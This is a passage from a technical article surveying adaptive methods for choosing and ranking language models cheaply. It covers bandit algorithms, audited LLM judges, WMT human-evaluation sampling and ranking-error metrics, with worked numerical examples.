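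Another source of predictions is a cheap model that answers all the questions. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses such predictions to adjust for luck in which questions a model receives. Suppose a cheap model gets 60% on the whole benchmark but 63% on the questions that an expensive model happened to receive. Those questions were probably a little easier than average, so if the expensive model scored 82% on them, the evaluator should lower its score. With a weight of 0.5, the adjustment is half of the 3 points, which gives 80.5%. The usefulness of the adjustment depends on how closely the cheap model's successes and failures match those of the expensive one, not on the cheap model's accuracy.

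In a case study, Ji and colleagues used open models to help choose among proprietary ones, and the adjustment consistently improved results. But they measured cumulative regret, so the size of the improvement does not apply to a search where only the final choice counts.

The savings from pairing partly overlap with the savings from using a cheap model to predict which questions are hard. If all the candidates answer the same questions and the weights are equal, the predictions adjust every candidate's score by the same amount, so the order stays the same. An evaluator who already pairs the candidates therefore can't expect the full additional saving from the predictions.

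### Language models as judges

For open-ended tasks, grading may cost more than the model call. Evaluators often use another language model to grade the answers, but these judges are biased, for example towards long answers or their own writing. A bias can change the winner unless it raises every candidate's score equally. If it does change the winner, collecting more grades from the same judge only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong candidate.

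Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* that no procedure can reliably find the best model from the judge's scores alone. Their proof uses two models that each receive a score of 1 from the judge half of the time and 0 otherwise. For the first model, answers scored 0 have a true value of 0.2, and answers scored 1 have a true value of 1. For the second model, the true values are 0 and 0.8. The first model is better, with a mean true value of 0.6 against 0.4. If the two models swapped places, the judge's scores would look the same, so any rule that uses only those scores must pick the wrong model at least half of the time in one of the two cases.

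The remedy is to have people check some of the answers. Ao and colleagues start with the judge's average score and add the average error found in these checks. They divide each error by the probability of checking that answer, so if people check one answer in ten, each error counts ten times. The evaluator can therefore check some kinds of answers more often than others without biasing the result, as long as every answer has some chance of being checked and the evaluator records that chance.

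Auditing is most efficient when the probability of an audit is proportional to the judge's typical error. If the judge is usually off by 0.4 on Spanish answers and 0.1 on English ones, people should check the Spanish answers four times as often. The procedure combines this rule with LUCB, which measures the current leader and its strongest rival, so most audits go to models that could still be the best.

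Ao and colleagues simulated four models with true scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, where an audit cost 20 times as much as a judge's score. With error capped at 5%, targeted audits cost 48–50% less than auditing a random tenth of the answers. In a separate comparison, auditing a tenth of the answers cost 1,603 units, compared with 10,500 for auditing all of them.

They also report that selection without audits never found the best model, and attribute this to the judge's bias. But the simulated judge had the same bias of 0.1 for all four models, which should not have changed their order, so the failure probably has another cause. The theorem doesn't depend on this simulation. The simulations don't show how much targeted audits would save with a real judge, whose errors may be harder to predict.

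*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (NeurIPS 2025) addresses the risk that a poor judge makes evaluation less efficient. Its method adjusts how much it relies on the judge as data arrive and falls back on real data when the judge is too inaccurate.

Predicted judgements can also reduce the number of human votes needed for a ranking. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a language model predicts which of two answers people would prefer for each prompt, and the procedure uses these predictions to choose which prompts to show human voters. The probability of naming the worse model in a pair as the better one stays below a chosen limit, however bad the predictions are.

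### Choosing which questions to label

Sometimes model calls are cheap but the correct answers are missing. For example, a company may have thousands of customer questions and need an expert to write each reference answer. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces Select-LLM for this situation. Every candidate first answers every question. The procedure then selects the question on which the models most likely to be the best give the most dissimilar answers. The expert writes the reference answer for that question, the procedure updates each model's probability of being the best, and the cycle repeats.

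Labelling a question doesn't help choose between the likely winners if they all answer it alike. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested a method based on this idea, Select-LLM, on 23 datasets, including translation, summarisation and mathematics, with stored answers from 156 models. Select-LLM needed fewer labels to find the best model than the strongest of five other methods on every dataset, by up to 81.8%. It needed up to 84.78% fewer to find a model close to the best.

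These percentages refer only to labels. With 50 models and 1,000 questions, the evaluator still needs 50,000 model calls. Each label scores all the models on the same question, which also helps rank them. But as weak models become unlikely to win, their disagreements have less influence on the choice of questions, so the procedure stops selecting questions to rank those models.

### When calls have different prices

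Most of these procedures count calls, although a call to a large model can cost many times as much as a call to a small one. GittinsEval, the procedure in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026), takes price into account when choosing which model to test next. It gives each model an index, which is how high the best alternative's score would have to be to make further testing of that model not worth the price. The index is higher if the model looks good, if its score is still uncertain or if its calls are cheap.

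The procedure always tests the model with the highest index. It stops when that model has already answered every question, because no further test is then worth running. An evaluator can also stop at any time before then, and the procedure recommends the model whose estimated score minus one standard deviation is highest. This penalty makes a model less likely to win because of a few lucky answers.

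When the procedure stops depends on how much the evaluator values accuracy relative to cost. Under the setting used in the main tests, if every call costs the same, testing continues only if 100 more calls are expected to improve the final choice by at least one percentage point. Xie and colleagues proved that the exact version of the rule is optimal if scores have bell-shaped noise of known size, the models are independent and the evaluator must fully test the model it recommends.

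The tests of GittinsEval used stored tables for GSM8K, AlpacaEval and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, with 103 to 152 candidates each. They also covered 57 subjects from the MMLU benchmark, each with 1,500 combinations of a model and a prompt format. Performance was measured by simple regret, the gap between the best candidate's score and the chosen candidate's score. GittinsEval often brought regret close to zero after collecting 1–2% of the answers in the full table, and its stopping rule typically ended the search at 1–10%. For the 122 candidates on GSM8K, 1–2% is an average of 10 to 20 answers per candidate.

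Xie and colleagues compared GittinsEval with seven other methods, including UCB-E, UCB-E-LRF and SySRs. At low budgets, it generally matched or beat these three on the smaller sets of candidates, and its lead was clearer on MMLU. On MMLU subjects with few questions, methods from Bayesian optimisation sometimes did slightly better.

The better-performing version of GittinsEval started with a rough estimate of each benchmark's difficulty, which Xie and colleagues derived from the same tables they used for testing. In a real search, that estimate would have to come from similar tasks or a separate sample. A second version without this estimate generally had higher regret.

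### Comparing the savings

The reported savings look very different, but they also measure different things.

| Method | Tested on | Compared with | Goal | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-E and UCB-E-LRF | 6 tables, 103–205 candidates | Full table | Best or equally good candidate | 5–15% of the cost |
| SySRs | 15 benchmarks | Earlier methods | Best model | Lowest average error; cost cut by up to a factor of three |
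| PULSE | 2 tables, about 2,200 models each | UCB-E | Best model in 95% of runs | Up to 46% fewer calls |
| GittinsEval | 3 tables and 57 MMLU subjects | Full table | Low simple regret | 1–2% of the cost |
| Select-LLM | 23 datasets, 156 models | Other ways to choose labels | Best model | Up to 81.8% fewer labels |
| Targeted audits | 4 simulated models | Random audits | Best model, 5% error cap | 48–50% lower cost |

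PULSE's 46% saving comes on top of what UCB-E already saves, so it doesn't mean that PULSE needs about half of the full table. GittinsEval's 1–2% is partly due to its more forgiving goal, since choosing a close runner-up adds very little simple regret.

An example shows the separate effects of dropping weak models and of pairing. Suppose that of 20 models, A scores 80%, B scores 78% and the other 18 score 60%. About 28 questions are enough to distinguish a 60% model from A. The table gives the total number of calls if each comparison is allowed a 5% chance of error, so a search with a 5% error rate overall would need more.

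| | Same number of questions for every model | Weak models dropped after 28 questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate questions** | 44,880 | 4,992 |
| **Shared questions** | 13,480 | 1,852 |

Dropping the weak models reduces the testing needed by a factor of 9, pairing reduces it by a factor of 3.3, and doing both reduces it by a factor of 24. If all 20 models were within 2 points of each other, dropping the weak ones would save much less, but pairing would help as much as before.

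In a full ranking, the evaluator can't drop the 18 weak models after 28 questions, because their order is still unknown. UCB-E and GittinsEval save almost entirely by testing weak models less, so most of their savings would disappear. Zhou and colleagues expect smaller savings for a full ranking. Shared questions, corrected predictions and audited judges make every model's score more precise for the same money, so those savings would largely remain. SySRs and PULSE save in both ways, and only their savings from pairing or prediction would remain.

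### What stored tables leave out

Zhou, Tolochinsky, Xie, Durmazkeser and their colleagues all tested their procedures on tables of existing results, looking up a stored answer instead of calling a model. Repeating a search hundreds of times and checking every result then takes little computation, but this approach leaves out several difficulties of a live evaluation.

A stored table usually has one answer per cell, but a model may answer the same question differently if asked again. Tolochinsky and colleagues note that agents' results vary so much that evaluators often run them several times per task. A search would then need a rule for when to repeat a question and when to ask a new one.

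The winner in the table may also not be the best model for new questions. If two models disagree on 10% of the questions in a 1,000-question benchmark, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1 point, so a half-point lead could easily be luck. A procedure that always finds the table's winner will choose the leading model even if its lead is luck. Zhou and colleagues partly allowed for this by also accepting models that were statistically indistinguishable from the winner.

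Costs are harder to reproduce than scores. Xie and colleagues used one price per model, although the real cost of a call depends on the length of the answer. Adaptive evaluation can also take longer, because each choice depends on earlier results. Larger batches reduce the waiting but make the search less adaptive. When Zhou and colleagues increased the batch size of UCB-E-LRF from 32 to 128 questions, its performance dropped significantly.

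With a full table, researchers can also see which settings work best. Zhou and colleagues chose a = 1 for UCB-E because it did best across their datasets, and Xie and colleagues similarly chose batch sizes and the trade-off between cost and accuracy. Someone testing new models has no such table and doesn't know whether the search will need 5% of the cells or 20%.

The share of calls saved doesn't account for the calls needed to measure how good the winner is. As with private testing on Chatbot Arena, the winner's average from the search tends to be too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found in tuning experiments on MMLU-Pro that reporting this score can change the decision about which system to deploy. An evaluator who needs a trustworthy score can test the winner on fresh questions, which takes one more call per question.

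## What happens to the rest of the order when sampling favours the top?

Most of the searches in the previous section save money by testing weak models less, which leaves the order of those models uncertain. Human evaluation of machine translation provides good data on how much less accurate the order becomes. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition in which annotators score the output of many translation systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the results from 2023 to 2025 to compare ways of dividing the annotators' work.

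Zouhar and colleagues used data from 37 campaigns, each for one language pair in one year, with about 290,000 human judgements. An average campaign has 15 systems and 570 items to translate. They ranked the systems by their average scores over all the items to get a reference order. In the simulation, every system first receives scores on five items. A procedure then repeatedly picks a system, and the simulation looks up that system's stored score on the next item in a fixed list. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and a range of budgets, and compared each resulting order with the reference.

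### Counting errors with and without weights

*Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs that two orders arrange the same way, minus the share they arrange differently. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, so each wrong pair lowers tau by 2/105, or about 0.019.

An evaluator who cares mostly about the top can use a weighted version. Zouhar and colleagues give the system in place r a weight of 1/r², and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights:

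weighted tau = (weight of the pairs in the right order − weight of the pairs in the wrong order) / total weight of all pairs.

When weighted tau compares rankings of 15 systems, the pair made up of the top two carries 35% of the total weight, and the 14 pairs that include the leader together carry 82%. Swapping first and second place lowers weighted tau from 1 to 0.29, while swapping 14th and 15th lowers it by less than 0.0001.

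The table gives the average results. The last column converts plain tau into the equivalent number of wrong pairs among 15 systems.

| Procedure | Weighted tau | Plain tau | Wrong pairs out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform evaluation | 0.924 | 0.892 | 5.7 |
| Sampling by 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 | 6.0 |
| Sampling by 1/rank² | 0.948 | 0.853 | 7.7 |
| Confusion minimisation | 0.950 | 0.881 | 6.2 |
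| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 | 6.4 |
| Successive halving | 0.937 | 0.834 | 8.7 |
| P-value rejects | 0.931 | 0.898 | 5.4 |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | 0.943 | 0.898 | 5.4 |
| Sampling that favours the bottom | 0.874 | 0.872 | 6.7 |

Sampling by 1/rank gives the system currently in second place half as many judgements as the leader, the one in third place a third as many, and so on. Compared with uniform evaluation, it closes about a third of the gap to a perfect weighted tau and adds only about 0.4 wrong pairs to the full order. In these campaigns, the ranking of the top improved a lot with very little loss of accuracy further down.

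The rest of the order might have been less accurate if there had been more items to choose from. The leader receives 30% of the judgements under this rule, so in an average campaign it runs out of its 570 items after about 1,900 of the 8,550 possible judgements. The simulation then has to give all remaining judgements to other systems. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the limited number of items caps how often a procedure can measure any one system.

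### Why elimination hurts the lower places

Successive halving, another name for sequential halving, produced the worst full order in the table, with three more wrong pairs than uniform evaluation. On the schedule described earlier, a field of 15 systems takes four rounds, and about half are eliminated after the first. Each of these has received one sixtieth of the budget, a quarter of its share under uniform evaluation. The standard error of its average is therefore twice as large, and no later evaluations can correct its rank.

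Successive rejects drops one system at a time, so systems in the middle stay longer than under successive halving. The first system dropped receives about 2.4% of the budget and the seventh about 3.9%, compared with 1.7% for both under successive halving. These larger shares are enough to avoid most of the damage to the rest of the order.

For the full order, permanent elimination matters less than the number of judgements the lower systems receive. Sampling in proportion to 1/rank² never excludes a system, but it gives the last of 15 only about 0.3% of the judgements after the initial five items, and it orders the full set almost as badly as successive halving does. Sampling in proportion to 1/rank gives the last system 2%.

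Elimination can even improve the full order if the rule for dropping a system takes its neighbours into account. The "P-value rejects" procedure drops the worst remaining system only if it is significantly worse than the next worst. By then, its place in the order is largely settled. This rule resembles the one Heckel and colleagues use for a full ranking. However, a near tie for last place keeps every remaining system in the evaluation, which helps explain why the procedure improved weighted tau only slightly.

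### Why UCB improves the whole order

UCB resembles the UCB-E procedure from the previous section, but its bonus also grows slowly with the total number of judgements. It always picks the system with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of judgements for that system and N is the total for all systems.

UCB allocates judgements by how close each system's score is to the leader's, not by rank. Suppose the leader has received 400 of 4,000 judgements, so its bonus is about 20 points on a scale of 100. A system that trails by 2 points reaches the same total of score plus bonus with 332 judgements, one that trails by 10 points with 180, and one that trails by 30 points with 65. Under sampling by 1/rank, the runner-up would get only half as many judgements as the leader, however close their scores were.

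UCB gives fewer judgements to clearly weaker systems and more to those near the lead. This improves the full order if most of the close pairs are near the top. Zouhar and colleagues observed that the systems' scores cluster towards the upper end of the scale.

A small calculation shows how much the position of the cluster matters. Suppose an evaluator has 800 judgements to divide among four systems, and single scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Uniform evaluation gives each system 200 judgements. The alternative gives 250 to each of the top three and 50 to the last.

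| True scores | Expected wrong pairs, uniform | Expected wrong pairs, last system gets 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 78, 76, 50 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 80, 54, 52, 50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the last system is so far behind that 50 judgements are plenty, and the other 150 help separate the leading three. In the second row, the last system belongs to a closely matched group, and its position within that group becomes less reliable.

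The WMT results fit this explanation. Favouring the bottom lowered plain tau by 0.020, while favouring the top to the same degree lowered it by 0.007. The two losses would be equal if the close pairs were spread evenly and all scores were equally noisy. Favouring the bottom did worse even though scores of weaker systems vary slightly more, which should make extra judgements there more useful. Zouhar and colleagues also tried a version of tau that gives the most weight to the last places. Even by that measure, favouring the bottom scored 0.922, barely above the 0.920 of uniform evaluation.

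However, the simulations didn't vary the clustering separately, so the evidence is indirect. In synthetic data with 50 models and bell-shaped true scores, UCB had no clear advantage over uniform evaluation even on weighted tau (0.935 against 0.937 when the noise was the same for all models). Those data have no cluster at the top, but they also differ from the WMT data in their noise and number of models. UCB's advantage in the full WMT order is also small, about 0.3 pairs out of 105.

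With unlimited items, UCB measures every system infinitely often, so all the averages converge to the true scores. If it stopped measuring a system, n would stay fixed while ln N kept growing, so the system's bonus would eventually exceed any rival's total. Zouhar and colleagues' proof includes a remark to this effect, yet they describe UCB as inconsistent, meaning that it might not find the right order even with unlimited data. They prove only that a procedure is consistent if every system's chance of selection always stays above some fixed positive number, and a procedure can be consistent without meeting that condition. UCB does measure weak systems more and more rarely, so their order may take a long time to settle.

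### The square-root rule

Sampling by 1/rank comes from a simple optimisation. Suppose the evaluator gives system m an importance weight wₘ and wants to minimise the weighted sum of the variances of all the averages. If single scores have variance σ² and system m receives nₘ judgements, that sum is

w₁σ²/n₁ + w₂σ²/n₂ + … + w_Kσ²/n_K,

and the numbers of judgements must add up to the budget. One more judgement for system m reduces the sum by about wₘσ²/nₘ². At the optimum this reduction must be the same for every system, since otherwise moving a judgement from one system to another would lower the sum. So nₘ² must be proportional to wₘ, and nₘ to √wₘ. With weights of 1/rank², the result is sampling by 1/rank.

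For example, three systems with weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/9 should get 60, 30 and 20 of 110 judgements. One more judgement of any of the three would then reduce the weighted sum by about σ²/3,600. This split makes the weighted sum 18% lower than equal shares would. If the noise differs between systems, the same derivation gives nₘ proportional to σₘ√wₘ, so a leader whose scores vary less needs somewhat fewer judgements than the simple rule gives it.

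Zouhar and colleagues prove that the rule minimises this weighted variance, which they use as a stand-in for ranking error because the error itself is hard to minimise directly. However, weighted variance ignores the gaps between the systems' true scores. Suppose three systems have true scores of 90, 70 and 68, individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the budget is 1,100 judgements. The square-root rule gives the systems 600, 300 and 200 judgements, and the lower two end up in the wrong order 14% of the time. If the leader gets 100 and the others get 500 each, this falls to 6%, and the leader's place is still practically certain. The second allocation is also better by weighted tau, although its weighted variance is higher.

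The simulations show the same limitation. When all places matter equally, the rule gives uniform evaluation, but UCB and p-value rejects both ranked the full field slightly better. When places are weighted by 1/rank, the rule gives sampling in proportion to 1/√rank. This scored 0.914 on the tau with those weights, compared with 0.918 for both UCB and sampling by 1/rank. The differences are small, so the rule remains a reasonable default for an evaluator who knows nothing about the gaps.

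With weights of 1/rank², the rule and a *greedy oracle* both averaged a weighted tau of 0.951. The oracle is given all the scores and always picks the system whose next score brings weighted tau closest to 1. The rule could still be far from optimal, because greedy choices can be. Zouhar and colleagues proved that finding the optimal allocation is NP-hard even when every score is known, so no known efficient method finds it in all cases.

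### Using the gaps

*Confusion minimisation*, which Zouhar and colleagues propose as an alternative, takes both the gaps and each system's own noise into account:

1. For every pair of systems, estimate the probability that their current order is right. With bell-shaped noise this is Φ(d/s), where d is the difference between their averages, s is its standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
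2. For each system, calculate how much these probabilities would rise if it received one more judgement and its average stayed the same.
3. Multiply each rise by the weights of the two systems, and add up the results for each system.
4. Score the next item for the system with the largest total, then repeat.

Suppose two averages, each based on 200 judgements, are 2 points apart, and the standard error of the difference is 2 points. The estimated probability that their order is right is 84%, and one more judgement raises it by about 0.03 percentage points. If the averages are 10 points apart, another judgement adds almost nothing because the order is already clear. If they are only 0.2 points apart, it adds about 0.005 percentage points because one judgement does little to settle such a close contest. For a given number of judgements, the gain is largest when the difference is about one standard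 error. Unlike a fixed-confidence procedure, the method therefore avoids spending most of the budget on a near tie that it is unlikely to resolve.

In the WMT simulations, confusion minimisation did no better than sampling by 1/rank on either version of tau. A likely reason is that the method has to estimate the gaps between systems from the same noisy scores. If a good system does badly on its first few items, it may appear so far behind that another judgement seems worthless. Confusion minimisation has a practical advantage when a new system joins late, because the system's average is uncertain and the method gives it more judgements until it has caught up.

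### When the easy items come first

All these results assume that items come in random order. An evaluator may prefer to start with the items that best separate the systems, but then two systems with different numbers of judgements have been tested on items of different difficulty.

Suppose items are ordered from easiest to hardest. System A averages 90 over the first 20 items and 80 over the first 100. System B is 5 points worse on every item. If A has answered all 100 and B only the first 20, their averages are 80 and 85, so B appears better.

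Zouhar and colleagues correct for this with a *linear estimator*, which treats each score as the sum of a system's quality, an item's difficulty and random noise. It estimates the qualities and difficulties from the scores collected so far, predicts the missing scores, and compares all systems on the full set of items. In the example, it would account for A's 5-point lead over B on the items they share. The table gives weighted tau for three procedures, with difficulty estimated by an automatic translation metric.

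| Order of items | Uniform | 1/rank, plain averages | 1/rank, linear estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Easiest first | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Hardest first | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| Hardest first, relative to annotation time | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.962 |

Starting with easy items does the most harm because it makes the systems with the fewest judgements, usually the weakest, look better than they are. Under successive rejects, weighted tau fell from 0.949 to 0.749. Starting with hard items makes weak systems look even weaker, which usually leaves the order intact. With the linear estimator, hard items and uneven sampling work well together. The best combination in the table pairs sampling by 1/rank with items that are difficult relative to the annotation time they require.

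### Uneven sampling in a live competition

In earlier years, WMT used automatic metrics to drop low-performing systems before human evaluation. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned human evaluation of all submitted systems except broken outliers, and listed 23 language pairs. To make this affordable, it planned a dynamic sampling mechanism that "gradually samples weaker systems less and less". Zouhar and colleagues report that the 2026 competition has since adopted dynamic sampling at scale. Uneven sampling therefore gives human judgements to some weak systems that would previously have received none.

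A live campaign can't show directly how uniform evaluation would have ranked the same systems, because the missing judgements were never collected. Annotators in a live campaign may also become stricter as weak systems appear less often, since they see better translations on average. This *annotator drift* doesn't show up in stored scores. Zouhar and colleagues expect it to be less of a problem for procedures that keep sampling every system. Sampling by 1/rank, for example, settles into a fairly stable mix of good and bad translations soon after the start, whereas elimination keeps changing the mix.

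WMT also planned to show annotators several translations of the same text at once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this format on English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and a professional translator. Showing three translations together cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and made annotators agree more closely.

A translation scored about 0.5 points lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. The study calls this effect very small, but the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart with three translations per screen. The effect largely averages out when every system appears equally often alongside randomly chosen others. Under dynamic sampling, the other translations on the screen get stronger as the campaign goes on, and the top systems receive more of their judgements late. This could make their scores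 slightly too low compared with those of systems that annotators judged mostly at the start.

### Sampling for the whole order

Some adaptive methods try to get the entire order right. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend adaptive testing from right-or-wrong answers to continuous scores, such as those for translations or summaries. Like the Rasch model in the previous section, their method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. It then ranks several models at once:

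1. Test every model on a few items and rank the models by estimated ability.
2. Find all neighbouring pairs whose order is still less than 95% certain.
3. Among the models in these pairs, pick the one for which another item would reduce the uncertainty most per dollar.
4. Test it on the item that is most informative at its estimated ability, and update the ranking.
5. Stop when every neighbouring pair is settled or the money runs out, and report any unsettled pairs as ties.

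A close pair at the bottom therefore gets as much attention as an equally close pair at the top. Balkır and colleagues tested this with 21 language models on nine combinations of a dataset and a metric. They ranked four models at a time and used the other 17 to estimate item difficulty. With an average of 87 measurements across all four models, about 2% of the full evaluation, the method reached a plain tau of 0.75. With the same number of measurements, random sampling reached 0.62, and a fixed set of the items that best separated the earlier models reached 0.71. Four models form only six pairs, so a tau of 0.75 means that an average of 0.75 pairs were ranked in the wrong order.

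At this budget, the method was right about 99% of the pairs it ordered with confidence, but it declared 51% of all pairs tied, while only 26% were tied in the full data. The 95% threshold applies to each neighbouring pair separately. Balkır and colleagues calculate that with five models, the chance of at least one wrong pair could reach about 18%.

On a Turkish–English translation benchmark, the fixed set of items did better than the adaptive method, with a tau of 0.93 against 0.76 under one metric and 0.80 against 0.67 under another. But the fixed set's average tau fell to 0.63, against 0.76 for the adaptive method, when Balkır and colleagues ranked models from three developers whose models they had not used to choose the items. The adaptive method also requires estimating the items' difficulties first, which took as much work as 68 full evaluations, so it saves work overall only after about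 70 later evaluations.

Whether favouring the top damages the full order also depends on how the evaluator turns the data into a ranking. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, compared 17 methods using an error measure that can represent either goal. For m agents and a chosen number k, the error is

α × (share of the true top k that the method misses) + (1 − α) × (share of wrong pairs among the true top k),

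with α = (m − k)/(m − 1). At k = 1, only naming the best agent counts. At k = m, only the full order counts. With eight agents and k = 3, naming the right three has a weight of 5/7 and ordering them has a weight of 2/7.

In synthetic tests with eight agents and 50 tasks that mostly gave the same order, UCB and uniform evaluation had the same average error of 0.003 for the top three. For the full order, UCB's error was 0.007 and uniform evaluation's was 0.002. This is the opposite of the WMT result, probably for two reasons. The synthetic scores are spread fairly evenly, so there is no cluster at the top that would benefit from extra measurements. This version of UCB also ranks agents by how often it has measured them, whereas Zouhar and colleagues rank them by average score. Two weak agents that UCB rarely measures have similar counts, so their order is partly random even when their averages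 clearly differ.

In a test with results from 57 Atari games, how scores were combined mattered far more than how they were sampled. Lanctot and colleagues defined the true order as the one that disagrees least with the rankings in the individual games. UCB and uniform evaluation both average scores across games, and both had errors of about 0.24 for the top three agents. The best method had an error of 0.019, even though it chose games and agents at random. It fits ratings to which agent did better in each comparison, so a large lead in one game counts no more than a narrow one. More measurements wouldn't solve the problem with averaging, because ranking agents by average score can differ from the true order even when every score is known exactly.

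## Which models should be tested further when only the leader matters?

An evaluator who needs only the leader can combine the methods from the earlier sections into one procedure:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the result, the smallest difference in score that would change it (ε), and the budget.
2. Leave out any model that is ineligible, for instance because it costs too much. Ask all the others the same randomly chosen questions.
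3. Compare each model with the current leader on those questions, and drop it if the leader is ahead by more than the margin of error.
4. Ask the remaining models another batch of shared questions and repeat step 3.
5. Stop when only one model is left, when the margin of error is below ε for every remaining rival, or when the budget runs out.

Suppose a company wants one of ten models to answer customers' questions, and a difference of less than 2 percentage points wouldn't affect its choice. Four of the models would score 80%, 79%, 76% and 73% on a very large set of such questions, and the other six 55% or less. The company plans to check the results after 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,500 questions. Its margin of error is three standard errors of the difference between two models on shared questions. If exactly one of the two answers correctly on 10% of the questions, that margin is about 3 × √(0.1/n)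 after n questions. The table shows a typical run.

| Questions so far | Margin for close rivals | Models tested | New calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 points | 10 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 4.7 points | 4 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 3 | 1,800 |
| 2,500 | 1.9 points | 2 | 3,000 |

The six weak models disagree with the leader more often. If they disagree on a third of the questions, their margin after the first round is about 16 points, which is smaller than the 25 or more points they trail by. The whole run takes 7,000 calls, while asking every model all 2,500 questions would take 25,000. The top two models are probably still within the margin of each other at the end, but this doesn't matter because whichever is ahead can be at most 1.9 points worse than the other.

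A single comparison with a 5% error rate needs a threshold of only 1.645 standard errors, but the best model is compared with nine rivals at up to four checks, so it has up to 36 chances to fall too far behind through bad luck. With a threshold of three standard errors and normally distributed noise, each has a probability of at most 0.135%, for a total of less than 5%. This 5% also covers the risk that the final leader is worse than the best model by more than the margin.

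If the budget runs out while several models remain, there is at least a 95% chance that the best is among them. The company might then prefer the cheapest. But a remaining model can trail the leader by almost one margin, and the leader can trail the best model by another, so the company is free to pick any of them only if the margin is below ε/2.

### Dropping a good model too early

The worst mistake is to drop the best model after a short first round, because no later data can correct it. Cutting the field to a fixed number of models is especially risky. Suppose the best model would score 80%, a rival would score 70%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. The rival will have scored at least as high as the best model about 22% of the time after 20 questions, but less than 2% of the time after 100. If several models would score around 70%, an evaluator who keeps only the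 top three after 20 questions can easily drop the best one.

A margin of error protects better because it is wide when there are few data, but the usual formula is unreliable in very small samples. If two models disagree on 7 of the first 20 questions and the leader is right on all seven, its lead is 3.3 standard errors. If the noise were bell-shaped, two equally good models would produce a lead that large about 0.05% of the time. The exact probability that a given one of them wins all seven disagreements is 1/128, or 0.8%. An exact calculation like this one is safer until the models have disagreed on a few dozen questions.

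Li and Wan's results showed that procedures that never formally drop a candidate can have the same problem. Wu and Zhou (2018) examined this problem for OCBA in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*. They proved that with K candidates, a total budget of T measurements and a fixed number N₀ of first measurements for each candidate, the error probability falls no faster than a constant times 1/T^((K−1)(N₀−1)).

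Their remedy, like Li and Wan's, is to make the first round a fixed share of the total budget instead of the customary 5 to 20 measurements per candidate. A longer first round leaves fewer measurements for separating the close rivals, so the evaluator shouldn't make it as long as possible. In the example, the first round uses a seventh of the calls.

### Mistakes at the other steps

If a benchmark's questions differ from those that customers will ask, more testing only makes the evaluator more certain about which model is best on the benchmark, and that model may not be the best one for customers.

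Question order can cause a similar problem in the first round. Many benchmarks group questions by topic, so the first 100 might all be about algebra, and the evaluator might drop a model that is weak at algebra but excellent at everything else. Drawing questions at random from the whole benchmark avoids this.

In later rounds, the evaluator may run out of questions before separating the finalists. Asking the same questions again averages out the randomness in each model's answers, but it doesn't show how the models would do on other questions. A provider may also update a model during a long test, so its early and late answers come from different versions.

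Extra checks raise the error rate above the planned level. The example's margin of three standard errors allows for four checks. An evaluator who checks the results after every question and stops as soon as the lead seems large enough needs a wider margin, such as those in the fixed-confidence procedures.

### Accepting a model within ε of the best

Eckman and Henderson (2018) argue in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* that the standard goal should be to find a candidate within ε of the best. The classical guarantee, which goes back to Bechhofer, applies only when the best candidate leads by at least ε. An evaluator can't know in advance whether it does, and in a large field the lead is often smaller.

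Eckman and Henderson constructed a deliberately strange procedure to show the weakness of the classical guarantee. It chooses the top candidate if that candidate is clearly ahead, and otherwise picks at random from those outside the top two. With enough measurements, it satisfies the guarantee, but it can choose a poor candidate when two good ones are nearly tied.

Under the stronger goal, ε is the smallest difference that matters for the decision. Setting it lower to be safe only uses extra evaluations to get precision that the evaluator doesn't need. The guarantee doesn't limit how bad the choice may be in the remaining 5% of cases. A cap on the expected simple regret would cover those cases too, although Eckman and Henderson note that such a figure can be difficult to interpret.

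Accepting any model within ε of the best also limits how much testing is needed. *Adaptive Multiple-Arm Identification* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives bounds that count every gap smaller than ε as ε, so the gap sum for n candidates is at most n/ε². For ten models, the cap is 25,000 with ε = 0.02 and 100,000 with ε = 0.01. Halving ε always quadruples the cap, but it raises the actual sum only if some gaps are smaller than the old ε. For example, if the runner-up trails by 5 points, reducing ε from 2 points to 1 doesn't change the sum.

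### When many candidates are good enough

When several strong candidates are close together, it is easier to find a good one, even though it is harder to identify the exact best. Suppose an evaluator has 100 prompts for a model, and 20 of them are within ε of the best. A random selection of 13 prompts has about a 96% chance of including at least one of those 20, so the evaluator can test only the 13 and ignore the rest.

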